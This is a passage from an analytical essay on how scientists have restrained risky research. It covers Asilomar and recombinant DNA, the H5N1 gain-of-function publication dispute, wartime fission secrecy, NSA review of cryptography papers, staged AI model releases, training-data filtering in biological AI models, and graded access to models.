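There were at least two other violations, of which Cook-Deegan counts only Martin Cline's. In 1980 Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) reports that Samuel Ian Kennedy, of the University of California, San Diego, admitted accidentally copying the wrong virus in violation of the guidelines. Of the three known breaches, only Cline's was deliberate, and others may have gone unreported.

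The rules were enforceable because the NIH could withdraw funding and colleagues could damage a violator's reputation. But violations were discovered haphazardly. A journalist exposed the San Francisco case, and an environmental group's request for documents led to the Harvard inquiry. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines described itself as "desperately understaffed".

Private companies are a better test of voluntary compliance because the guidelines did not bind them. Grace finds that they followed the rules anyway, often more strictly than universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. Cook-Deegan also writes that privately funded researchers complied. Neither had an audit of company laboratories to rely on, and some of the compliance may not have been voluntary. The National Library of Medicine's history describes how the Food and Drug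 Administration (FDA) and other federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel compliance. A drug company that needed FDA approval would have had good reason to follow the guidelines even without an order.

Control over funding alone would probably not have restrained private research on recombinant DNA. When the US government withheld funding from research on in vitro fertilisation, the work continued in private clinics, where officials could neither control nor monitor it. With recombinant DNA, private researchers had reason to follow the guidelines because they feared lawsuits and legislation, and following rules the public already knew about offered some protection against both.

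### Criticisms of Asilomar

The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people out of the conference. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objected that it considered only the experiments its participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial uses and misuse. Berg and Singer replied that time was short and that such applications were not imminent. Berg and Baltimore also thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, which evidence could help answer.

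A three-day meeting could reasonably leave biological weapons largely off its agenda, but the omission limits what Asilomar achieved. Using weakened bacteria protects against accidents, but someone trying to make a weapon can choose a stronger strain. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) explains that many people then regarded biological weapons as a largely settled matter because of the new treaty against them. Later revelations that some governments had defied the treaty showed that they were wrong. One working group at the conference did recommend an international ban on military uses.

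Critics also suspect that the scientists regulated themselves to keep others from doing so, and there is good evidence for this. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", arguing that a law would be too inflexible. One working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, and the organisers declined to publish its view at length. Krimsky thinks they wanted to avoid appearing divided, which might invite outsiders to take over. Stanley Cohen, one of the technique's inventors, voted against authorising the organisers to write the final statement. He and Boyer later said that people had been afraid to speak or vote as they wished.

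Rules written to avoid legislation can still be good. The wish to avoid it gave the scientists a reason to produce precautions that would convince outsiders, and the NIH could relax its guidelines far more easily than Congress could amend a statute. But the same motive would have become dangerous if the evidence had suggested that the experiments were hazardous, because a group that wants to resume its experiments may be poor at deciding to abandon them, even if it is good at designing precautions. Grace doubts that the participants would have halted a large part of their field over a moderate but unproven risk.

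The hazards that prompted the moratorium turned out to be close to non-existent. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon changed his mind and later complained that for a couple of years he had thought about regulations instead of science. The usual defense of the moratorium is that a small chance of a very large disaster can justify a short delay, and that nobody in 1974 could reliably estimate that chance. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes Berg taking this view in a March 1977 television interview: "In that time and place it was the right thing to do."

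The good outcome also means that nobody knows how much protection the rules gave. Grace makes this point with a hypothetical microbe that escapes about once a month, until better procedures halve the chance of escape. If the microbe causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the amount of illness, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month. The guidelines did make biochemists learn safer habits. Many who had rushed into the field had never handled dangerous microbes, and some poured live cultures down the drain. The new habits were useful whatever the danger of recombinant DNA.

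### The fiftieth anniversary

Scientists have often held up Asilomar as a model of responsible self-government. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the approach can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but that it has eventually produced distrust. People who had no part in a decision are more likely to react against it later. Berg, by contrast, thinks scientists earned trust by announcing the dangers themselves and inviting the press.

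The Cambridge episode gives both of them some support. As Hurlbut would expect, local politicians did not accept rules that scientists had agreed among themselves. But when the city gave residents the time and information to study those rules, they endorsed nearly all of them. This suggests the public might have accepted the rules sooner if more non-scientists had helped to write them. However, one city is weak evidence for any claim about public trust over fifty years.

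In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for an anniversary summit. They discussed many more subjects than in 1975, including biological weapons, AI, and engineered organisms meant to live outdoors. They issued no joint statement, but over the next three months participants drafted 27 recommendations, called "entreaties", each of which needed the support of at least a tenth of attendees. The 1975 proposals had passed with only a handful of votes against. The lower threshold lets more opinions through, but a funder looking for rules to adopt would have to choose among 27 documents.

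Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that it was hard to imagine another meeting like the one in 1975. Very few people could do the work then, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. He now also thinks that researchers should not be the only people with a say. One case discussed at the summit shows how little control developers have over published work. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

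### The H5N1 experiments and the publication dispute

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, although doctors may have missed many mild cases. It did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because ferrets catch and transmit influenza much as people do.

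Such work is often called *gain-of-function* research, which in this dispute means giving a microbe a new or stronger ability, particularly to spread or cause disease. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their results proved the danger of a natural pandemic and would help officials recognise threatening changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that a published method might help someone start one on purpose. They also doubted that officials could watch wild birds and poultry closely enough to use the findings.

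Both teams had already done the experiments and submitted papers, so the first argument was about whether to limit what they published. In December 2011 the American government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation, and it had no power to censor a journal. Physicists had withheld results about nuclear fission during the Second World War, but biologists had no established way to send sensitive details only to the people who needed them.

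Flu experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted one in April. The attempt to withhold the details delayed the papers by only a few months, and both had appeared in full by the end of June.

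### The moratorium of 2012 to 2013

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and scientists discuss the risks. They later extended the pause to about a year.

No breach of this moratorium became public. As in 1974, few laboratories could do the work, and the people who called for the pause included leaders of the field. But they called for it after completing the most controversial experiments, so it disrupted Fouchier and Kawaoka's research less than it would have a year earlier. The pause also could not undo the risk of misuse once the papers were published. Its main possible benefit was to prevent accidents in further work while governments decided on precautions.

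The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, saying that its aims had been met in many countries and that scientists should resume only where the authorities had settled the conditions for the work. The American government had not yet settled its conditions, and it published its funding criteria the following month. The wider disagreement had barely narrowed. The flu researchers had no common statement sorting experiments by risk, like the one participants had voted on at Asilomar. Many of their strongest critics were epidemiologists and security specialists who had no part in the decision to resume.

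### American funding rules since 2014

Accidents at government laboratories revived the debate over gain-of-function research in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these mistakes involved such research, but they weakened the argument that well-run laboratories could be trusted with it.

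In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The measure affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later exempted around half of them. Because the pause relied on federal funding, it could not stop a laboratory funded by another government or a private donor.

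The administration commissioned a formal assessment of risks and benefits, which the 2012 moratorium had lacked. Independent experts had already produced very different estimates of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, given the precautions in his own laboratory, such an accident should happen less than once in billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had extrapolated from past infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied the effects of several safeguards. As with Asilomar's two barriers, his result depended heavily on whether the safeguards would fail independently.

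The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of proposals expected to create more dangerous forms of potential pandemic microbes. Only a few projects went through this review in its first years. The department approved new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka without announcing it. Journalists found out in 2019 that the deliberations were secret, and critics complained. By contrast, the NIH committee on recombinant DNA had opened its meetings to the public.

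The Covid-19 pandemic turned a dispute among specialists into a partisan one. Republicans accused the NIH of having paid for gain-of-function research on coronaviruses in Wuhan, and NIH officials denied that the work met the government's definition. The argument depended heavily on a term that officials and scientists used in different ways, and it did not settle where the virus came from. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy covering more microbes and all federally funded research, to take effect on 6 May 2025.

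President Trump replaced that approach the day before it was due to start. His executive order ended federal funding for what he called dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research funding for up to five years. Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money.

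That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that some scientists did not consider gain-of-function work. The order had allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one. This second funding pause covered more research than the one in 2014 and had no clear end date. Laboratories planning proposals for 2026 could not be sure which experiments the eventual rules would permit.

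### Why the two pauses ended differently

Recombinant DNA researchers could make their experiments safer without giving up what they wanted to learn. A biologist studying the insulin gene, for example, could use weakened bacteria to copy it. In the flu experiments, the ability to spread between mammals was both the subject of the research and the source of the danger. Researchers could add air locks and vaccinate staff, and some could answer their questions using harmless viruses or isolated parts of dangerous ones. But testing whether a complete H5N1 virus could become airborne meant risking the creation of an airborne strain.

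New evidence also helped to settle the argument over recombinant DNA. As laboratories ran thousands of experiments without harm, confidence grew and the NIH could gradually relax its rules. A clean record is much less reassuring in flu research, where the feared event is a pandemic that might happen once in thousands of laboratory-years. If ten laboratories work for ten years and the true risk is 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that nothing will go wrong. Supporters and critics of the flu research can therefore keep their original estimates after seeing the same record.

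Compromise also benefited more people in genetic engineering than in influenza research. Recombinant DNA was useful to almost every molecular biologist, and soon to industry, so thousands of people gained from rules that let the work continue. Only a few laboratories needed to make H5N1 more transmissible. Other virologists feared that broad restrictions would cover their routine work, and had little to gain from a compromise that drew attention to their field.

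The risk of misuse made agreement even harder. Asilomar's organisers had set the question aside, but the flu researchers faced it as soon as they submitted their papers. Better containment would not have satisfied critics who feared that someone would misuse the published method, and secrecy would have defeated the researchers' stated aim of warning health officials around the world. A rule acceptable to both sides would have had to cover who could see the results as well as how to do the experiments safely.

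## Withholding results in physics, cryptography and AI

The flu researchers had no system for sharing dangerous results only with the people who needed them. Physicists in 1939 and American cryptographers around 1980 had the same problem, and AI developers have it now. Researchers in all three fields have chosen to limit what they publish.

### What withholding can gain

Withholding a result delays other people only until they discover it themselves, steal it or guess it. The length of the delay depends heavily on how many people are looking. Suppose each competing laboratory has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding and publishing the same result. The secret would last ten months on average with one competitor, about two and a half months with five, and just over one month with twenty.

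The delay also has to be useful, for example by giving software companies time to repair a weakness or by keeping a weapon from an enemy until a war is over. A laboratory that withholds a result risks losing credit for it, because scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes first.

Withholding results can itself be evidence of secret work. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign country has a secret weapons project. The country's papers on the subject would stop 90 per cent of the time if it had such a project, and 5 per cent of the time if it did not. If the papers do stop, the physicist should raise the estimate to 67 per cent.

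### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, who wrote most of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. He realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the process might repeat and release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

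In the winter of 1938 to 1939, the discovery of *fission*, the splitting of uranium atoms, made the danger more realistic. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause at least one more. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely and answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the possibility was real and take precautions.

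On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. In reminiscences printed in Fleming and Bailyn's *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible. In the letter itself, he wrote only that some restriction might be needed and that he would cable if the physicists in New York agreed on one. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium experiments and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

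The Columbia physicists had independently made the same discovery. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When he saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released in each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

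On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf sent the French group a telegram with a more detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. A group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the work could be kept secret but went along with the plan.

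Joliot refused within a week. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. His group also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had made the French discovery first, so the secret seemed to be out already. Smyth instead writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, that Joliot apparently refused because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

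The journals' plan nearly solved the priority problem, but it could not make the groups trust one another. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, and it had agreed to wait, but Joliot's group believed that laboratories everywhere were racing towards the same result. The French went ahead partly because they misjudged what others would do, as can happen in a stag hunt.

After Joliot's refusal, Columbia asked the journal to print its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. This was too high, as the true figure is about 2.5, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits the French paper with prompting official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

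But withholding the results might have gained only a few months. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, stresses in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same lines of research. The French paper also alerted the British, so withholding it might have slowed Germany's opponents as much as Germany.

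### How American physicists censored themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States largely kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up papers that could establish their reputations. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

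Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back one of his own papers, on reactor design, and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. The most important case was the finding by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon a suitable *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the finding secret, but agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request.

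German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and tried to use heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Holloway's interview suggests other reasons why the German project failed, including a divided research community and a leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, who may not have been eager to build a bomb.

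A voluntary system fails if authors don't recognise that a result is dangerous. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in a process for making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would release harmless papers and circulate the rest to a small group. Breit promised authors that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart dates the proposal to about the beginning of June, and Smyth to a meeting in April.

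Within weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission, without any government involvement. Breit needed to persuade only a few editors because the field depended on a handful of journals. Many authors accepted the arrangement because of the war. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

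Publication restraint is easier for authors to accept when they expect it to end. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in which the army said it wished to relax wartime secrecy and make scientific information generally available where national security allowed. The statement did not list the papers to be released.

### What Soviet physicists inferred from the silence

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says instead that Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, and his colleagues noticed the gap, and that it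 confirmed their fears and made them try harder to convince the government.

Spies probably did more to start the Soviet project than the missing papers did. They could report how a bomb might work, which nobody could infer from the absence of papers. The review's author doubts that Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. A British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941, and Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 after receiving further intelligence about German work.

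Published work had also helped Soviet physicists. Holloway explains in the museum's interview that two of them calculated how much material a bomb would need by building on a paper the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. The American committee therefore faced an awkward choice, because printing the papers would have helped foreign physicists, but withholding them showed those physicists that the subject mattered. The gap would have been less conspicuous if publication had stopped earlier, while few people were reading about fission.

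### The review of cryptography papers

Cryptography is the study of how to keep messages secret. The American government had little competition in the subject until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two people could agree on a secret key even if others overheard their exchange. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break.

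In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work, that it and its authors might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered he worked for the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the university's lawyer thought publication was lawful but still advised Hellman to present his two students' papers for them at a conference that October, because a tenured professor could better withstand a prosecution. The conference passed without incident.

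Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that NSA director Bobby Inman denied any attempt to suppress academic work. But in 1978 the Patent Office ordered computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison, and withdrew the order only after protests.

Inman first sought a law restricting cryptography research, but found no support in Congress and then turned to voluntary cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. Its members had no security clearances and had not asked for them.

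The group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result. Davida, the group's only dissenter, warned that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

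By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA raised security concerns about two of them, and in both cases the parties reached an agreement. Because the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, many authors must have taken part. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 per cent of papers. Neither figure measures how often authors withheld a paper because they expected an objection.

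The scheme put little burden on most authors, because journals and the NSA considered their papers at the same time, and the agency seldom objected. Wallerstein also points out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and that the NSA had the technical competence to judge their work. The agency was still dissatisfied, and worried that a paper with a major breakthrough might go unnoticed or reach a journal before anyone had assessed the danger.

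A leak in 1989 showed that one objector could easily defeat the scheme. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that Xerox had held back a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who later became Drexler's ally in nanotechnology. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish it, although the agency said it had no record of reviewing it. One of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Merkle disagreed with the release.

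Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review process lasted for a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. A system based on personal cooperation suited a few dozen academics much better than a growing industry. The NSA could also influence the field by reviewing grant applications and helping set national standards. In the 1970s it had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which is easier to break, for the standard cipher that banks and businesses used. This weakened the encryption in common use but did not prevent anyone from publishing stronger ciphers.

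The harm was smaller than Inman had feared, because people outside governments were slow to adopt strong encryption. He came to share Hellman's concern about poorly protected companies, and said that if he were deciding again he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Wider secrecy might therefore have made the country less secure. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted following his ego during the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right. Researchers with a breakthrough have a strong personal interest in publishing it, just as an intelligence agency has an interest in keeping it quiet.

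### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers have traditionally published their papers, code and often the models themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent and sometimes convincing prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published a small version, withheld the full one, and described the decision as an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November, while researchers at four outside institutions studied the risks.

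OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's writing as only slightly more credible than that of the version half its size. The nine-month delay therefore probably prevented little harm, although OpenAI could not have known that in February.

Other people also copied the model before OpenAI released it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own version and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy in July. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, saying he did not want to undermine a norm that might matter more for later models. Preventing copies through persuasion would have required convincing everyone who could afford the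 computing.

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an online service instead of releasing its weights. This let the company monitor how customers used the model, cut off those who misused it, and charge for access. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Somebody posted the weights online about a week later, and Meta could not retrieve the copies that thousands of people then downloaded.

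### Impact statements and release norms

Academic conferences tried to make authors think about harm without restricting what they published. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible harms and benefits. Brent Hecht and colleagues had argued in 2018 that peer reviewers should demand such disclosures, because computer scientists habitually described only the benefits of their work.

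Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied 300 of the statements. Authors wrote about subjects such as privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but some were much more specific than others about who might suffer and how. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the conference's statements and compared them by subject, location and type of employer. They concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives to discuss harms. Authors gained little by describing a serious danger and risked alarming a reviewer.

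In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that still covered harmful effects but let authors answer more briefly. The studies examined what authors wrote, so they don't show whether writing it changed anyone's research. Authors also wrote their statements after finishing the work, which was too late to affect most decisions.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and charities, recommended in 2021 that researchers consider possible harms early in a project and that conferences review risks separately from scientific quality. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had warned in 2020 against copying the norms of computer security, where researchers generally disclose a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Publication helps defenders if they can act on it quickly. Companies can often fix faulty code within weeks, but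 they have no comparable way to make people harder to deceive with AI.

### What companies withhold in 2025 and 2026

Leading companies now withhold far more than they did in 2019. Most keep the weights of their best models private, along with details of the training data and methods. Companies averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led project that scores them on what they disclose. The researchers asked more demanding questions in 2025, so the scores exaggerate any decline, but companies still leave much undisclosed.

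Companies sometimes acknowledge withholding results for both commercial and safety reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI left the model's size and training methods out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. In September 2024 OpenAI hid the step-by-step reasoning of its o1 model from users and again listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

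Withholding the method gained OpenAI only about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model with similar test results and an account of how it had trained the model. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's work may not have been entirely independent.

Commercial secrecy also affects research papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI and made approval harder to get. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was protecting its competitive position. The embargo may also slow down malicious users, but a policy designed for safety would need to select papers by how dangerous they were rather than how useful they were to rivals.

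The strongest evidence of a safety motive is a restriction that costs a company money and gives defenders something useful to do. Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which the company kept from general release until June 2026, partly fits this description. In April it gave selected technology companies and software maintainers a preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Anthropic gave up some sales during those months but gained publicity and closer relations with large customers, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

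In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 for more safety testing, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI researchers then trained a copy for harmful uses to estimate what an attacker might achieve, and the company released the models in August. OpenAI also published the test, which gave outsiders something to criticise that an unexplained delay would not have.

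### Hazardous data in biological models

Biological AI models have made publication restraint more specific. These models learn from proteins or genetic sequences and can propose new ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers have used such models to design viruses that infect bacteria, which may help fight antibiotic resistance. Similar abilities could help someone design a harmful protein or virus.

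In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences. Screening DNA orders was a clever safeguard because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. But the signatories did not promise to withhold their models, and no one was responsible for checking their purchases. The purchasing commitment also required little change from signatories whose usual suppliers already screened orders.

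Some developers have gone further by leaving hazardous data out of training. EvolutionaryScale removed certain data on viruses and toxins when training the open version of its ESM3 protein model, released in 2024. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data for its Evo models. In the developers' tests, Evo 2 performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as intended. But later evaluations showed that further training on such data could restore some of the missing ability.

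In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from language models' training data and found little effect on the models' general abilities. The filtered models resisted later training on this material better than models with safeguards added after training. They could still use hazardous information that a user supplied, so filtering works best alongside other protections.

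Leaving data out of a model's training set makes misuse harder but not impossible, and it works best against people who lack the skill or data to retrain the model. It also hinders legitimate research, because a model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against them.

### Secrecy, outside checking and graded access

The main objection to withholding results is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes in research they cannot see. Publishing the American measurement of carbon, for example, would have exposed the German physicists' error, so secrecy helped the Allies by leaving that error uncorrected. An AI company that keeps its safety research secret risks leaving its own mistakes uncorrected, and the public may suffer from them as well.

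Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether it is justified. The cryptography study group had to take the NSA's concerns largely on trust, and a company that calls its model too dangerous to release asks for similar trust. Its staff may know the model better than anyone else, but they also have shares, careers and reputations at stake.

Supporters of withholding reply that a mistaken release may be irreversible, while a company can end a mistaken delay at any time. This is a good reason to begin cautiously with an unfamiliar model, but a weaker reason to keep a test result secret, because a company can often report that a model failed a safety test without explaining how to exploit the failure.

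*Graded access*, which gives different people different degrees of access according to need and trustworthiness, is a more practical answer. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described a range of options in 2023, from keeping a model entirely private to publishing all its parts. The main choices differ in what outsiders can check:

| Access | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
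|---|---|---|
| Answers through an online service | How the model responds to questions | The company can restrict tests or change the model |
| Supervised access to the model's inner workings | How it produces answers, and how it behaves without safeguards | Somebody has to choose whom to trust |
| Weights that anyone can download | Almost all of the model's behaviour | Nobody can withdraw the model |
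| Weights, code and training data | How the developers built the model as well as how it behaves | A malicious user gets the most help |

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only ask a model questions may miss serious faults. Auditors can search for these faults more directly if they can also examine the model's inner workings and train it further. A company can give them this access without making it public, by having them work on its premises or through a secure computer.

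Biologists have shown how a graded system can work for a single dangerous result. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-designed proteins could evade the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Before publishing, they spent months working confidentially with suppliers and governments on a repair, which greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect. They left the most sensitive data with a non-profit organisation that checks who is requesting it and why. This is close to the kind of system the flu researchers lacked in 2012, though the Microsoft team had the advantage of finding a weakness that others could repair.

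Graded access still gives power to whoever decides who qualifies. A company may favour friendly evaluators, and terms of service may discourage others from testing a model without permission. Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. An independent body could also choose the evaluators, just as the cryptography scheme had an appeal committee meant to provide some independence from the NSA. Somebody without a stake in the company could then judge whether the secrecy was doing any good, although leaks would still be possible and become more likely as more people gain access.

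## Red lines in embryo editing, solar geoengineering and mirror life

A red line is meant to stop people from making something at all, whereas secrecy and graded access deal with work already done. Biologists have drawn red lines against making gene-edited babies and mirror life. Many climate scientists have long treated solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet, as close to forbidden. A Chinese scientist made gene-edited babies anyway, and private companies have ignored the objections to solar geoengineering. No one has made mirror life, but it is not yet possible to do so.

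### What a red line requires

A research community that wants to prevent something from being made has to define it precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether anyone has made it. "A baby born from an edited embryo" is precise enough, but "dangerous biology" is not. The definition also has to exclude useful related work, because researchers who expect to lose their own projects will oppose the red line. Embryo editing is closely related to gene therapy for patients, and mirror life to research on drugs made from mirror-image molecules.

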